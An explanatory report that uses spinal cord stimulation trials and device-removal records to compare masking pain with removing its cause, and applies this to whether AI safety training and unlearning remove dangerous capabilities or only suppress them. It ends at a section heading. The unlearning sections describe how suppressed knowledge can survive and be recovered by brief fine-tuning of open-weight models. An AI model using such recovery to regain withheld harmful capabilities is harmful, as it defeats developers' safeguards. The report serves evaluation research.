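# Masking or removal: what spinal cord stimulation for pain suggests about testing AI safety training

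## Pain stimulation, safety training, and the difference between masking and removal

Spinal cord stimulation (SCS) is a treatment for chronic pain. A surgeon places electrodes next to the spinal cord, and a small implanted generator sends electrical pulses through them. Doctors have used it since 1967, mainly for patients whose pain has persisted despite drugs or surgery. It often relieves the pain, but it is not meant to repair the damage causing it.

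Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a similar problem. They train models to withhold dangerous help, or try to make them forget dangerous material. When a model then stops producing such material, it may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer show it. This report uses "masking" for pain and "suppression" for models to mean that an effect no longer appears under ordinary conditions but its cause remains, whereas "removal" means the cause is gone. Neither the pain research nor the machine-learning research discussed here makes this comparison, so it needs checking case by case.

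### Neuropathic pain and the stimulator

Ordinary pain begins when tissue damage, such as a burn or a broken bone, excites nerve endings that send a signal to the brain. Neuropathic pain starts in the nervous system itself. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as pain "caused by a lesion or disease of the somatosensory nervous system", which carries signals for touch, temperature and pain. *Manual Massage Therapy for Neuropathic Pain*, a review that quotes this definition, adds that changes in those pathways can keep the pain going after the original injury has healed. Common causes include diabetes, shingles, cancer, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury. Patients describe the pain as burning or like electric shocks. *Pathology of pain and its implications for therapeutic interventions* reports that neuropathic pain affects 7 to 10% of the general population.

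The cause of such pain therefore has at least two parts: the damaged nerve, and a change that the damage sets off in the spinal cord and brain. In this change, which researchers call central sensitisation, pain-signalling neurons respond more strongly than before, even to input that was once too weak to excite them. Caylor, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Spinal cord stimulation in chronic pain*, place central sensitisation at the centre of chronic pain. A treatment could in principle calm the sensitised neurons without repairing the damaged nerve. Whether that counts as masking or partial removal depends on which part of the cause one means.

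The hardware is much the same from one maker to the next. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* for Boston Scientific's stimulators lists thin leads that carry the electrodes, an implanted pulse generator with a battery, a programmer for the clinician to set the pulses, and a remote control for the patient to turn the stimulation on and off. The leads lie in the epidural space, just outside the membrane around the spinal cord. A trial stimulator delivers the same pulses from outside the body.

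Before the generator is implanted, the patient usually tries temporary stimulation from an external unit for some days and reports whether it helps. The trial usually counts as a success if pain falls by at least 50% and painkiller use stays stable or falls. The regulator's summary rules out a permanent implant for patients who get no effective relief in the trial.

Eldabe, Duarte and colleagues (2020), in *Does a screening trial for spinal cord stimulation in patients*, ran the first randomised test of how informative it is to pass a trial period of stimulation. At three British hospitals, they assigned 54 patients to a trial period, with an implant only if they passed, and 51 to an implant without a trial period. Of the 47 who went through the trial period, 42 passed. Six months later, the average pain score, on a scale from 0 to 10, had fallen from 7.5 to 4.3 in the first group and from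 7.5 to 4.5 in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The trial period was a poor predictor of pain relief at six months. Among the 41 patients in the trial group with results at that point, 15 had at least half their pain relieved, and all 15 had passed the trial. But 24 of the 26 patients with less relief had also passed, so sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 8%. The sensitivity figure is uncertain because three of the five patients who failed the trial were lost to follow-up. If all three had done well, sensitivity would have been 83%. Specificity hardly depends on these missing results. *Does a Screening Trial for Spinal Cord Stimulation in Patients*, the follow-up at 36 months, again found no benefit to patients from the trial period. The trial period measures the patient's own report of pain over about a week, without examining the nerve, and in this study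 it poorly predicted even the patient's report six months later.

### Gate control, and what the tingling does

The treatment is based on the gate control theory of pain, which Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed in 1965, two years before the first device. In sensory nerves, thick, fast fibres called Aβ fibres carry light touch, and thinner Aδ and C fibres carry pain. All of them send signals to the dorsal horn, a region at the back of the spinal cord that processes the signals before passing them up to the brain. Melzack and Wall suggested that activity in the thick fibres excites small inhibitory neurons there, which reduce the pain signals passed on and so "close" the gate, while activity in the thin fibres quiets those neurons and opens it.

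SCS applies the theory directly. The thick touch fibres run up the back of the spinal cord in bundles called the dorsal columns, close to the electrodes. A pulse makes a fibre fire, sending impulses both up and down from that point. The downward impulse reaches side branches that enter the dorsal horn, where it should set off the inhibition. The upward impulse reaches the brain. *Model-based analysis of subthreshold mechanisms of spinal cord stimulation for pain* describes these upward impulses as the source of the buzz or tingle that patients feel, which clinicians call paraesthesia.

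On the gate control account, the tingling that spinal cord stimulation produces is a by-product. The impulses that cause it also inhibit pain signalling in the spinal cord, before the signal reaches the brain, so tingling and pain relief would tend to occur together even if the sensation did nothing for the pain. Recent medical reviews, however, describe the tingling as masking the pain. Patel, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Spinal Cord Stimulation*, write that the pins-and-needles sensation "masks the underlying pain sensation", and Vlachou, Sarridou and colleagues (2025), in *Spinal Cord Stimulation*, also speak of masking. There was a practical reason to link tingling with relief, because with conventional settings, overlap between the tingling and the painful area was for a long time the best technical predictor of success.

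Tingling and pain relief can also each occur without the other. Parker, Karantonis and Single (2020), in *Hypothesis for the mechanism of action of ECAP-controlled closed-loop systems*, describe patients whose relief has faded although the device still delivers its pulses and the tingling still falls in the right place. All three worked for Saluda Medical, which makes stimulators. Some newer settings relieve pain without producing tingling. The best known delivers 10,000 pulses a second, compared with about 50 in conventional stimulation. A randomised trial called SENZA-RCT compared the two in 198 patients with chronic back and leg pain. Patel and colleagues report that after 24 months, 76.5% of patients on the fast setting counted as responders for back pain, against 49.3% on the conventional one. He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical applications of invasive spinal cord stimulation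 in neurological disorders*, point out that the trial had no sham group and that patients could have guessed their setting from the tingling. Those are good reasons to doubt the size of the advantage, but they give less reason to think that relief requires tingling, since the patients who felt none did at least as well.

A nerve fibre fires when a pulse delivers enough charge, which is the pulse's strength multiplied by its duration. At 10,000 pulses a second, each cycle lasts only 100 microseconds, while a single conventional pulse may last from 100 to 500. Short, weak pulses can stay below the firing threshold of the touch fibres and so go unfelt. Caylor and colleagues report proposals that these pulses still shift the electrical state of nearby neurons enough to change how those neurons behave.

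Beyond that, researchers disagree. *Differential Modulation of Dorsal Horn Neurons by Various Spinal Cord Stimulation Strategies* raises the possibility that touch fibres play no significant part at 10,000 pulses a second. A computer model in *Surround Inhibition Mediates Pain Relief by Low Amplitude Spinal Cord Stimulation* suggests that they do play a part when pulses are weak and delivered at ordinary rates. In the model, pulses at 60% of the strength needed for a patient to feel them still made some touch fibres fire and quietened the pain-signalling neurons. The touch fibres fired irregularly, which may be why the brain registers no tingle. Both claims could be right, since they concern different settings.

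*Mechanisms of spinal cord stimulation for the treatment of pain* (Jensen and Brownstone, 2018) describes evidence against the gate control account, even for conventional stimulation. If stimulating touch fibres simply shut a gate on pain, SCS should dull the pain of a fresh injury, but it does little for that pain. The best-understood form of inhibition between sensory fibres also begins and ends within about a second, whereas pain relief builds up over minutes and can continue after the stimulation stops. Finally, in the neck, the fibres from the legs run nearer the midline than those from the arms, so a midline electrode should produce tingling in the legs first, but the tingling starts in the arms.

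Jensen and Brownstone conclude that the pulses probably act on the dorsal horn itself, and they hypothesize that the target is a type of inhibitory neuron there, the islet cell. In animals, cutting the dorsal columns above the electrode weakens the effect of SCS but doesn't abolish it, which suggests that the older account is incomplete rather than simply wrong.

The dispute affects whether SCS counts as masking. If SCS only holds back signals from a damaged nerve, it masks the pain, whatever the exact circuit. But Vlachou and colleagues also review animal experiments in which stimulation calmed inflamed support cells in the dorsal horn, which help maintain the sensitised state. If the same happens in patients, SCS would undo a little of what sustains the pain. A patient could report less pain in either case.

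### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Language models are trained in stages, beginning with pretraining. In this stage, developers use a very large body of text to adjust a neural network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The parameters come to store information about chemistry, programming and the plots of novels because that information improves the predictions. Developers don't assign each subject its own set of parameters. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including instructions for doing harm.

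Developers then train the model further on much smaller sets of examples and ratings, a step called fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning teaches the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Safety fine-tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests or otherwise avoid harmful behaviour. Developers train the model on dangerous questions paired with refusals, or on scores given to its own answers, which adjusts its parameters until it is likely to refuse.

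This creates a gap between a model's capability (what it can do under some conditions) and its tendency (what it does under ordinary conditions). A locksmith who declines to open a stranger's door has the capability without the tendency. Simply asking a model questions tests both at once. If it fails to explain how to make a nerve agent, the reason may be that it lacks the capability or that it tends to refuse, and counting failures does not distinguish the two. A latent capability is one that does not appear in ordinary use but that someone can bring out with little effort.

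Unlearning is the attempt to go further than safety fine-tuning and make a trained model lose chosen material. A person may invoke a legal right to have personal data deleted, a publisher may object to the use of its books, or a developer may want a model without useful knowledge of weapons. Researchers apply the word to nearly any method with one of these aims, regardless of what the method achieves. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should be reserved for a much stricter result. The loose use is too common to avoid, so here "unlearning" means the attempt and "removal" means the strict result.

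### Removal as equivalence to retraining

The strict standard comes from older work on machine learning, and Yoon and colleagues restate it for language models. The training data D is split into the forget set F, which is the part to be removed, and the rest, R. The obvious way to get a model free of F is to train a new one on R. An unlearning method instead uses F to modify the old model, with less computation than retraining. It succeeds if nobody could tell the modified model from a retrained one.

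Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions. Write L(changed) for the distribution of models that the unlearning method produces, and L(retrained) for the distribution that results from training on R. Exact unlearning requires

L(changed) = L(retrained)

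for every choice of D and F. Large models practically never meet this condition. The approximate version picks a measure of distance between distributions, Dist, and a tolerance τ, and requires

Dist(L(changed), L(retrained)) ≤ τ.

One common choice is adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its data. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible outcomes, the probability that the changed model falls in that set may be at most e^ε times the probability for the retrained model, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely for one model than for the other. If both numbers are zero, this is the same as the exact definition.

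Yoon and colleagues allow Dist to compare either the parameters or the behaviour of the models, and the choice affects what the comparison shows about relearning. If the changed model and one that never saw F have identical distributions over parameters, any later step, including further training, leads to the same spread of results for both, so the changed model relearns F as slowly as the other learns it. Matching behaviour doesn't guarantee this, because two models can answer every test prompt alike and still diverge after an hour of training. The definition of removal for a model therefore has to include the speed of relearning.

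Under this standard, a retrained model may still answer questions about the forgotten material because other documents in R contain the same facts, and a correctly changed model should then answer them too. A retrained model may also sometimes guess correctly. The lowest possible score on the forgotten subject is therefore the wrong target, because a model that refuses everything scores zero but resembles no retrained model. The standard also covers skills the model gained from F. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems. If the model later refuses those problems but is still better at mathematics because it was trained on them, the influence of F remains.

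The definition is harder to apply to safety, because the thing to remove is seldom a list of documents. "Forget how to make bombs" could mean forgetting assembly instructions or the general chemistry behind them. Yoon and colleagues treat that choice as a policy decision, separate from the problem of deletion. That seems right about the wording of the request. But once someone has decided what to remove and gathered the relevant documents into a set F, it makes sense again to compare the model with one trained without F, and matching that model is the clearest meaning "gone" can have. Cost is a real obstacle, since nobody will retrain a leading model from scratch to check one deletion. Yoon and colleagues reply that a smaller retrained model, or a copy saved before F was introduced, can stand in for the ideal reference as long as the developer discloses the substitution.

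### Methods that change the answers

Most of what researchers call unlearning has a different aim, and Yoon and colleagues classify the methods by intention. One group lowers the probability of particular outputs. They call this suppression, a narrower use of the word than the one above. The simplest such method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make a text more likely, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less likely. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) find that gradient ascent moves the model along a new path rather than back along the original one, and leaves most of the internal representations intact.

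Obfuscation scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, so that it answers with noise or very low confidence. A model never trained on the subject would instead respond as it does to questions about other subjects its training barely covered. Knowledge editing replaces one association with another, so that the model gives a new answer about a person or a fact. Refusal training teaches the model to decline or say "I don't know", and most safety fine-tuning is of this kind. Developers can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and use an external filter to block certain questions or answers.

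The borders between these groups are blurred, as Yoon and colleagues concede, and one system may combine several. None of the methods is guaranteed to produce a model equivalent to a retrained one. Any of them counts as suppression, in the wider sense of the word, if the underlying knowledge survives, and there is reason to expect that it often does. *SoK* (2025), an overview that also sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove or suppress knowledge, reviews findings that many methods meant for removal may in practice work as suppression. Shankar and colleagues, who focus on methods that use gradients to adjust parameters, found none that produced a model equivalent to a retrained one.

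Suppression is sometimes enough. If the only worry is that a chatbot's users might read a private address, a model that reliably withholds the address solves the problem, and Yoon and colleagues agree. This is even more true of pain treatment, since patients come because they hurt, and relief is worth having while it lasts even if it repairs nothing. But what a model retains despite its refusals matters a good deal when people can change its parameters, as anyone can by downloading an open-weight model and training it further.

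Comparing a treated model with a control can help show whether training masked knowledge or removed it. Suppose a developer treats a model so that it answers none of 100 questions about a family of toxic solvents. A tester then trains it briefly on ten documents about those solvents, and it answers 80. The model may have kept the knowledge, or the ten documents may have taught it. To help distinguish these possibilities, the tester gives the same documents to a control, a model built the same way but never trained on the solvent literature. If the control also reaches 80, the relearning is no evidence that any knowledge survived the treatment. If it reaches only 15, the treated model had kept most of what it needed. The evidence is stronger if the treated model's extra correct answers concern facts that appear in none of the ten documents. Both models could have scored zero before the retraining,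 so the first test alone can't show whether the treated model kept the knowledge.

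## Relief that fades: a five-year trial and the records of removed devices

If pain returns while a stimulator is still running, the stimulator probably never removed the cause of the pain. Researchers have to follow patients for years to find out how often this happens, and they need to compare them with similar patients who never had a stimulator to know what effect the device had. A trial at Maastricht University Hospital in the Netherlands is one of the few that have done both.

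### The Maastricht trial

The patients had complex regional pain syndrome (CRPS), a severe, burning pain in a hand or foot that usually follows an injury or operation and spreads beyond the injured area. In type 1, once called reflex sympathetic dystrophy, doctors find no damaged nerve. *Spinal Cord Stimulation in Patients with Chronic Reflex Sympathetic Dystrophy* (Kemler, Barendse and colleagues, 2000) reports a trial that enrolled 54 patients who had had the condition for at least six months without lasting help from drugs, nerve blocks or physical therapy. None could work. Of the 21 with an affected foot, 10 used a wheelchair.

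The trial randomly assigned 36 patients to a group offered SCS with physical therapy and 18 to a group offered physical therapy alone. The physical therapy was half an hour of graded exercises twice a week for six months. Patients in the SCS group had at least a week of test stimulation and received a permanent device if their pain fell by at least half or if they rated themselves "much improved". Of the 36, 24 qualified. The other 12 had only the physical therapy, but the main analysis still counted them in the SCS group.

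At six months, average pain had fallen by 2.4 cm on a 10 cm scale in the SCS group and risen by 0.2 cm in the other group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Fourteen of the 36 patients in the SCS group rated themselves much improved, compared with one of the 18 in the other. Use of the affected hand or foot did not improve in either group, and Kemler and colleagues concluded that SCS "treats pain but not the disease itself". Function is an imperfect measure of the disease, however, because, as they acknowledge, wasted muscles and stiff joints may keep a limb from working even if the disease improves. *Impact of Spinal Cord Stimulation on Sensory Characteristics*, which reports sensory tests on the same patients, also found no effect on detection thresholds.

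The benefit lasted at least two years. Kemler, De Vet and colleagues (2004) reported in *The effect of spinal cord stimulation in patients* that pain was still 2.1 cm lower in the SCS group and unchanged in the other group, and that 43% of the SCS group rated themselves much improved, compared with 6% of the other group. In *Effect of spinal cord stimulation for chronic complex regional pain syndrome*, Kemler, de Vet and colleagues (2008) found that at five years the two groups had similar results for pain relief and everything else they measured. The difference between the groups had already disappeared by the third year, according to Pramhas, Boryshchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Sustainability of Pain Reduction from Trial Stimulation to Long-Term Follow-Up*.

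The two groups could have ended up alike because the SCS group lost its gain or because the other group caught up. Kemler and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they describe as the diminishing effectiveness of SCS. The trial was small, and the five-year analysis left out 10 of the 54 patients, so it could have missed a modest remaining benefit.

It is also uncertain how much of the early benefit came from the electrical pulses. Patients could feel the tingling, so they knew whether they had a working device. Kemler and colleagues thought a placebo response unlikely, partly because the results at one month and six months were much the same. That argument looks weaker given the later results, because six months may have been too soon for a placebo response to wear off. Pain scores in the SCS group had also improved after patients learned their assignment and test result but before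 they received the permanent device. The researchers sensibly measured later changes from these improved scores. Trials with placebo stimulation test the effect of the pulses more directly.

### Why the implanted patients look better

The SCS group's average understates the pain relief among patients with a permanent device, because 12 of the 36 patients never received one. At six months, the 24 implanted patients reported an average fall in pain of 3.6 cm, compared with 2.4 cm for the whole group. The two figures agree if the other 12 patients' pain did not change, because 24 × 3.6 ÷ 36 = 2.4.

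The whole groups differed by 2.6 cm, but only two-thirds of the SCS group had a device. Dividing 2.6 by ⅔ corrects for this dilution and gives an effect of 3.9 cm per implanted patient, assuming that being in the SCS group did nothing for patients who got no implant. Comparing the implanted patients directly with the physical therapy group gives 3.8 cm.

The same correction doesn't help at five years. If the whole groups hardly differ, dividing the difference by two-thirds still leaves it small and enlarges its uncertainty by the same factor. Yet when Kemler and colleagues compared the 20 implanted patients still in the analysis with 13 who had received physical therapy, the implanted patients rated their treatment higher overall (p = 0.02) and perhaps had more pain relief (p = 0.06).

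But chance no longer decided who was in each group. All 20 had passed a week of test stimulation, whereas the 13 had never taken the test, and about a third of them would presumably have failed it. People who pass may have more variable pain, higher hopes of treatment or a better general outlook, any of which could put them ahead five years later with or without a stimulator. The device may still have been helping some of the 20, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of patient selection, and it covers only 33 of the 54 people who entered the trial.

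Even so, 95% of the patients with an implant said they would repeat the treatment for the same result. This may be consistent with the fading. The question covers all five years, including two in which the treatment had on average worked, and someone for whom everything else has failed may think two better years are worth an operation. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how much pain the device was relieving by the end.

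### What the removal records count

In ordinary practice there is usually no comparison group, and the clearest sign of failure is an explant, the surgical removal of the device. Gatzinsky and colleagues examined the records of 400 Swedish patients, independently of the manufacturers. According to NYSORA's *Long-term spinal cord stimulator failure*, a summary for anaesthetists, 24% of the patients had had their device removed, and the estimated risk of removal over ten years was 38%. The ten-year figure is higher because it allows for the many patients who had not yet had their device that long.

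*Explant rates of electrical neuromodulation devices in 1177 patients* (Al-Kaisy, Royds and colleagues, 2020) did a similar count at one London centre and found lower rates. *Neuromodulation and Habituation* (Patil, Levasseur and Gupta, 2024) cites a US study of more than 79,000 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. *The actual duration of spinal cord stimulator use in patients* (Song, Lee and colleagues) used South Korean national insurance claims to follow 373 patients with CRPS.

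| Record | Patients | Devices removed | Removals for lost pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (NYSORA) | 400 | 38% within 10 years | 55% |
| London (Al-Kaisy and colleagues) | 1,177 | 17.8% within 5 years, 25.2% within 10 | 66% |
| US Medicare (Patil and colleagues) | over 79,000 | 17.6% within 5 years, 22.0% within 7 | – |
| Vienna (Pramhas and colleagues) | 155 | 28% by last follow-up | 81% (17 of 21 patients studied in detail) |
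| South Korea (Song and colleagues) | 373 | half within 4.4 years | not recorded |

The London and Medicare removal rates are nearly the same at five years. The gap between London and Sweden at ten years is larger, and part of it is unrelated to pain. In Sweden, 18% of removals happened because the patient's stimulator was unsafe in an MRI scanner, a problem mostly of older models. If those patients would otherwise have kept their devices, this explains about half the gap. The Medicare figures cover only rechargeable stimulators fitted from 2013 onwards, so they exclude the oldest equipment and operations to replace spent batteries. The Korean patients all had CRPS, the condition in which the Maastricht benefit disappeared.

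A hospital's notes may include the reason a stimulator was removed, such as that it no longer helped, but the Korean claims show only that a surgeon took it out. Song and colleagues therefore can't tell whether a device was removed because it stopped relieving pain, because of an infection or because the patient recovered, though they think recovery is the least likely reason.

Removal is a late sign of lost relief, and often it never happens. A patient whose stimulator has stopped helping may leave it in place, switched off, to avoid another operation. The British trial by Eldabe and colleagues suggests there could be many such patients. Three years after implantation, only 21 of the 66 patients the researchers could reach had at least half their pain relieved. Surgeons had removed four devices among all 105 people in the trial, none of them for lack of relief. Two came out because of infection,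 one because it would not switch on and one because it hurt where the generator sat.

### Averages over the patients who stay

Patients who still have a stimulator can't all be counted as successes either. In *Long-term outcomes of spinal cord stimulation for refractory phantom limb pain*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 18 patients at a Beijing hospital who had stimulators for pain felt in an amputated limb. After a median of six and a half years, 13 of them (72%) still had the device. Their average pain had fallen from 8.9 to 2.8 out of 10 during the test period, but was back up to 6.2. The number with at least half their pain relieved fell from all 13 during the test to five after a year, three after two years and one at the last follow-up.

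Studies that report pain scores only for people who kept their devices also overstate how well relief lasts, because they drop the patients who did worst. Pramhas and colleagues found that earlier long-term studies, which left out patients after removal, reported average falls in pain of 2.3 to 5 points. Their own 71 patients from Vienna had had their implants for a little over four years on average. Pain fell by 1.9 points when they counted everyone, 2.3 when they left out patients whose devices had been removed, and 2.7 among the 28 who returned a pain diary.

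These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and the first two figures depend on a statistical model that filled in missing scores. Still, all the differences are in the expected direction. Selective counting can't explain the fading itself, because pain rose by about 1.6 points from the test period to the last follow-up whether or not the analysis included the removed devices.

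Surveys have the same weakness when many patients don't reply. *Long‐term efficacy of 10 kHz spinal cord stimulation* reports that, about four years after implantation, none of the 57 respondents with painful diabetic nerve damage had had a device removed because relief faded. Another 85 former participants did not complete the survey. The two groups had looked alike at two years, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether they stayed alike over the later period the survey was meant to cover. In Belgium's national register, fewer patients filled in the questionnaires over time, and *Multidisciplinary Approach to Spinal Cord Stimulation for Persistent Spinal Pain Syndromes* reports that those who did had been more satisfied after the test period than those who didn't.

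*Long-Term Effectiveness of Spinal Cord Stimulation Beyond 24 Months* (Wiśniewski, Szczupak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 reports with at least two years of follow-up and found that the benefit lasted more often than it disappeared, especially in patients with back and leg pain after surgery and in recent studies of diabetic nerve pain. Only ten of the reports came from randomised trials, and even those can lose their comparison group. In a trial of 100 patients with pain after back surgery, 48% of those assigned to SCS had at least half their leg pain relieved at six months, against 9% of those assigned to ordinary care. After that, as He and colleagues note, patients switched between treatments, which made the long-term comparison hard to interpret.

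Wiśniewski and colleagues propose a better measure, the share of all patients who received an implant who still have a working device that helps them, reported together with the share lost to follow-up. If "helps" means "relieves at least half the pain", the result for the Beijing series is 1 in 18 (about 6%) instead of 72%.

### Why relief fades

Some fading has a mechanical cause. The lead can slip, so that the pulses reach the wrong fibres and the tingling moves away from the painful area. In the Maastricht trial, 5 of the 24 implanted patients had problems with the electrode's position within six months, and a single operation corrected the problem for four of them. Song and colleagues add that scar tissue can build up around the electrode and obstruct the current. Loss of efficacy strictly means that relief fades although the device is working as intended, so a slipped lead doesn't count,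 but a patient at home may notice only that the pain is back.

When pain relief fades and doctors have ruled out faulty equipment and misplaced tingling, they usually call the loss habituation, or tolerance. Patil and colleagues give estimates that it affects between 13% and 26% of patients. They compare it to opioid tolerance, in which the body adapts to a drug and the same dose does less, and suspect that constant stimulation makes neurons adapt in a similar way. The biology is poorly understood. Because doctors diagnose habituation by exclusion, the diagnosis describes the loss of relief without showing that any neuron has adapted.

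The disease may also get worse. A stimulator that cancels the same amount of pain every year will then seem to fail, because more pain remains. Pramhas and colleagues say they cannot exclude this, and they also suggest that a placebo response may fade. An expensive operation raises expectations, and in one trial 12 weeks of sham treatment lowered pain by 3 points. Patients may also report more relief than they feel if they know that the permanent implant depends on their scores during the test period.

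In principle, clinicians could tell these explanations apart. If the disease has progressed, pain with the stimulator off should be worse than it was before the implant. If the nervous system has adapted, a rest from stimulation should restore the effect. If a placebo response has worn off, almost any change to the treatment might help for a while, including a new setting that delivers no stimulation. But in practice several causes may act in the same patient, and Pramhas and colleagues conclude that the reasons for the loss remain unclear.

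If relief faded because of adaptation or a worsening disease, the stimulation masked the pain for a time, but the source of the pain remained. If the early relief included a placebo response, the pulses themselves may have masked less pain than the early scores suggested.

### Reprogramming, new waveforms and pauses

When relief fades, clinicians first change the strength, rate or position of the pulses. If that fails, they may try a different waveform, or pattern of pulses, such as 10,000 pulses a second or short bursts separated by pauses. Patil and colleagues collect encouraging results from such switches. In one study, 81% of patients who had habituated to conventional stimulation had their pain fall by more than half after switching to 10,000 pulses a second. In another, 76% of patients who had used conventional stimulation for at least 90 days had less pain after two weeks of burst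 stimulation.

Patil and colleagues also report on stimulation holidays, in which the patient turns the device off for a time. Among patients whose relief from high-frequency stimulation had faded, 57.5% again had at least half their pain relieved after a pause averaging 17 days, and the relief lasted for six months. This is better evidence for adaptation than relief from a new waveform would be, because the patients went back to the same treatment that had stopped working. It isn't conclusive, because even a weak effect might feel large after more than two weeks without stimulation, and without a comparison group nobody knows how many patients would have improved anyway.

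Most salvage results share that problem. A new programme gives a patient fresh reason for hope, and two weeks is too short to tell whether the new relief will fade like the old. When planning their own trial, Kriek, Groeneweg and colleagues noted in *Comparison of tonic spinal cord stimulation, high-frequency and burst stimulation in patients* (2015) that raising the pulse rate could bring relief back, but that no prospective trial had yet investigated this. Patil and colleagues cite one randomised, double-blind trial, MULTIWAVE, in which letting patients switch or combine waveforms raised the responder rate by 25%. However, Eldabe and colleagues saw no clinically relevant difference at three years between patients on conventional, high-frequency and burst settings, although their trial was too small to compare them properly.

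Reprogramming doesn't always restore relief. In Vienna, every patient whose device was removed because of lost relief had first gone through three to five reprogramming attempts. Patients whose relief came back kept their stimulators and aren't in that count, so it doesn't show how often reprogramming works.

### What the test period predicts

The evidence above suggests that patients do best during test stimulation. In Vienna, average pain fell from 6.8 to 3.3 during the test but had risen to 4.9 by the last follow-up. *Large-scale real-world data on a multidisciplinary approach to spinal cord stimulation* reports that physical and psychological complaints in the Belgian register also eased during the test, increased again over the first six months with the permanent device and then levelled off.

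The amount of early relief might still help identify the patients who will do well later. Pramhas and colleagues examined whether relief during the test period predicted removal of the device, and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.66. This means that if we randomly pick one patient whose device was later removed and one who kept it, there is a 66% chance that the first had less relief during the test period. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.

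The best cut-off was a 39% fall in pain. Among patients who did better than that, 80% kept the device, which is not much higher than the 70% among all patients. About half of those below the cut-off had it removed. A disappointing test is therefore a reason for caution, but these figures are rough because the data include only 21 removals.

Some older studies found the test period more informative. Pramhas and colleagues cite one in which 86% of patients who passed went on to do well. Such studies provide little evidence about how patients who fail would have done with an implant, because they seldom receive one. The British trial avoids that problem. At three years, 31% of the patients who went straight to a permanent device had at least half their pain relieved, compared with 33% of those who had a test period first.

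### Five patients who no longer needed the device

A few patients have their stimulators removed because their pain has gone. In *Successful removal of permanent spinal cord stimulators in patients*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues reviewed ten years of records for 40 Korean patients with CRPS and found five such cases. Each had stopped all medication for nerve pain and then spent at least six months with the stimulator off before surgeons removed it. They had used their stimulators for 17 to 59 months. All five returned to their work or studies, compared with five of the other 35.

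These cases are interesting because the patients stayed free of pain for six months without drugs or stimulation. A treatment that only masks pain should stop working once it is turned off, perhaps after a short delay. Their relief lasted, so whatever had been producing the pain had stopped doing so.

But the series doesn't show that the stimulator was responsible, because CRPS sometimes gets better by itself. Kemler and colleagues wrote in 2000 that about one patient in five returns to a normal level of functioning. The five patients who recovered in Lee and colleagues' series all had type 1 CRPS, and they made up a similar share of the 27 type 1 patients (18.5%). The comparison is loose because Kemler's figure concerns function and includes milder cases. Still, it shows how few recoveries would need an explanation other than natural improvement. The five were also much younger than the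 rest, with an average age of 27 against 43, and younger patients may be more likely to recover whatever the treatment.

Lee and colleagues had no comparable patients without stimulators, so they could not tell how many patients would have recovered anyway. They also report p < 0.01 for the difference between type 1 and type 2, in which none of 13 patients recovered. That appears to be a mistake, because Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.15.

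Stimulation may have helped these patients recover, perhaps by making it bearable to use the limb again. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign similar young patients to stimulation or other care, then switch off every stimulator and see whether more people in the first group stayed well. Such recoveries seem to be rare. In the Swedish records, about 4 of the 96 removals happened because the patient no longer needed the device. In the Beijing series, one patient whose battery had run down was still satisfied with the pain control and did not have the battery replaced.

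## Stimulators switched on and off without the patient knowing

The Maastricht patients knew from the tingling that their stimulators were working. That tingling also made it almost impossible to compare SCS with a placebo, an imitation that patients can't tell from the real treatment. For decades nobody had a convincing one, because a patient who felt nothing knew that the device was doing nothing. Hara, Andresen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Effect of Spinal Cord Burst Stimulation vs Placebo Stimulation on Disability* that the tingling may even strengthen the placebo response, because it is an obvious sign of treatment.

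Stimulation that patients can't feel made a fair comparison with placebo possible. The clinician raises the strength until the patient first notices a tingle, then sets the device to a fraction of that level. The patient then feels no tingling whether the stimulator is on or off, so researchers can include placebo periods in which the implanted device delivers no stimulation.

Such trials are still rare. The *Media Statement* from MTAA, the trade association for Australian device makers, cites the ethical difficulty of offering patients placebo surgery. That difficulty is smaller for a stimulator than for most implants, because every patient can have the same operation and receive real stimulation for part of the trial. According to *Striking errors in the methodology, execution, and conclusions of the Cochrane Library* (Durbhakula, Broachwala and colleagues, 2023), manufacturers also have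 little incentive to pay for a placebo trial, because the FDA doesn't require one when a comparable device is already on the market.

### The Norwegian trial

Hara and colleagues ran their trial at St Olavs University Hospital in Trondheim with money from a regional research fund. Each patient's leg pain had persisted after lower back surgery and averaged at least 5 out of 10. 65 patients tried ordinary, tingling stimulation for two weeks. Eleven got too little relief and four declined to go on. The other 50, whose leg pain had fallen by at least 2 points, received a permanent stimulator.

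Each patient was then scheduled for four three-month periods, two with burst stimulation and two with placebo stimulation, in random order. In this crossover design, patients serve as their own comparison. The bursts came 40 times a second, each with four pulses, at 50 to 70% of the lowest strength the patient could feel. In the placebo periods, the stimulator was off.

To keep the setting secret, one nurse opened a sealed envelope for each period and programmed the device. The patients, surgeons and statistician did not know what the envelope contained. Patients received no remote control until the trial was over. The researchers also chose a generator that needs no recharging, presumably because a battery that never ran down would have revealed the placebo.

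At the end of each period, patients guessed which setting they had been on, and 100 of 171 guesses (58%) were right, slightly more than expected by chance. A few patients may have noticed a clue or felt some benefit. Knowing the setting would tend to make stimulation look better than it was, so imperfect masking is unlikely to explain the result that follows.

### A difference of 1.3 points

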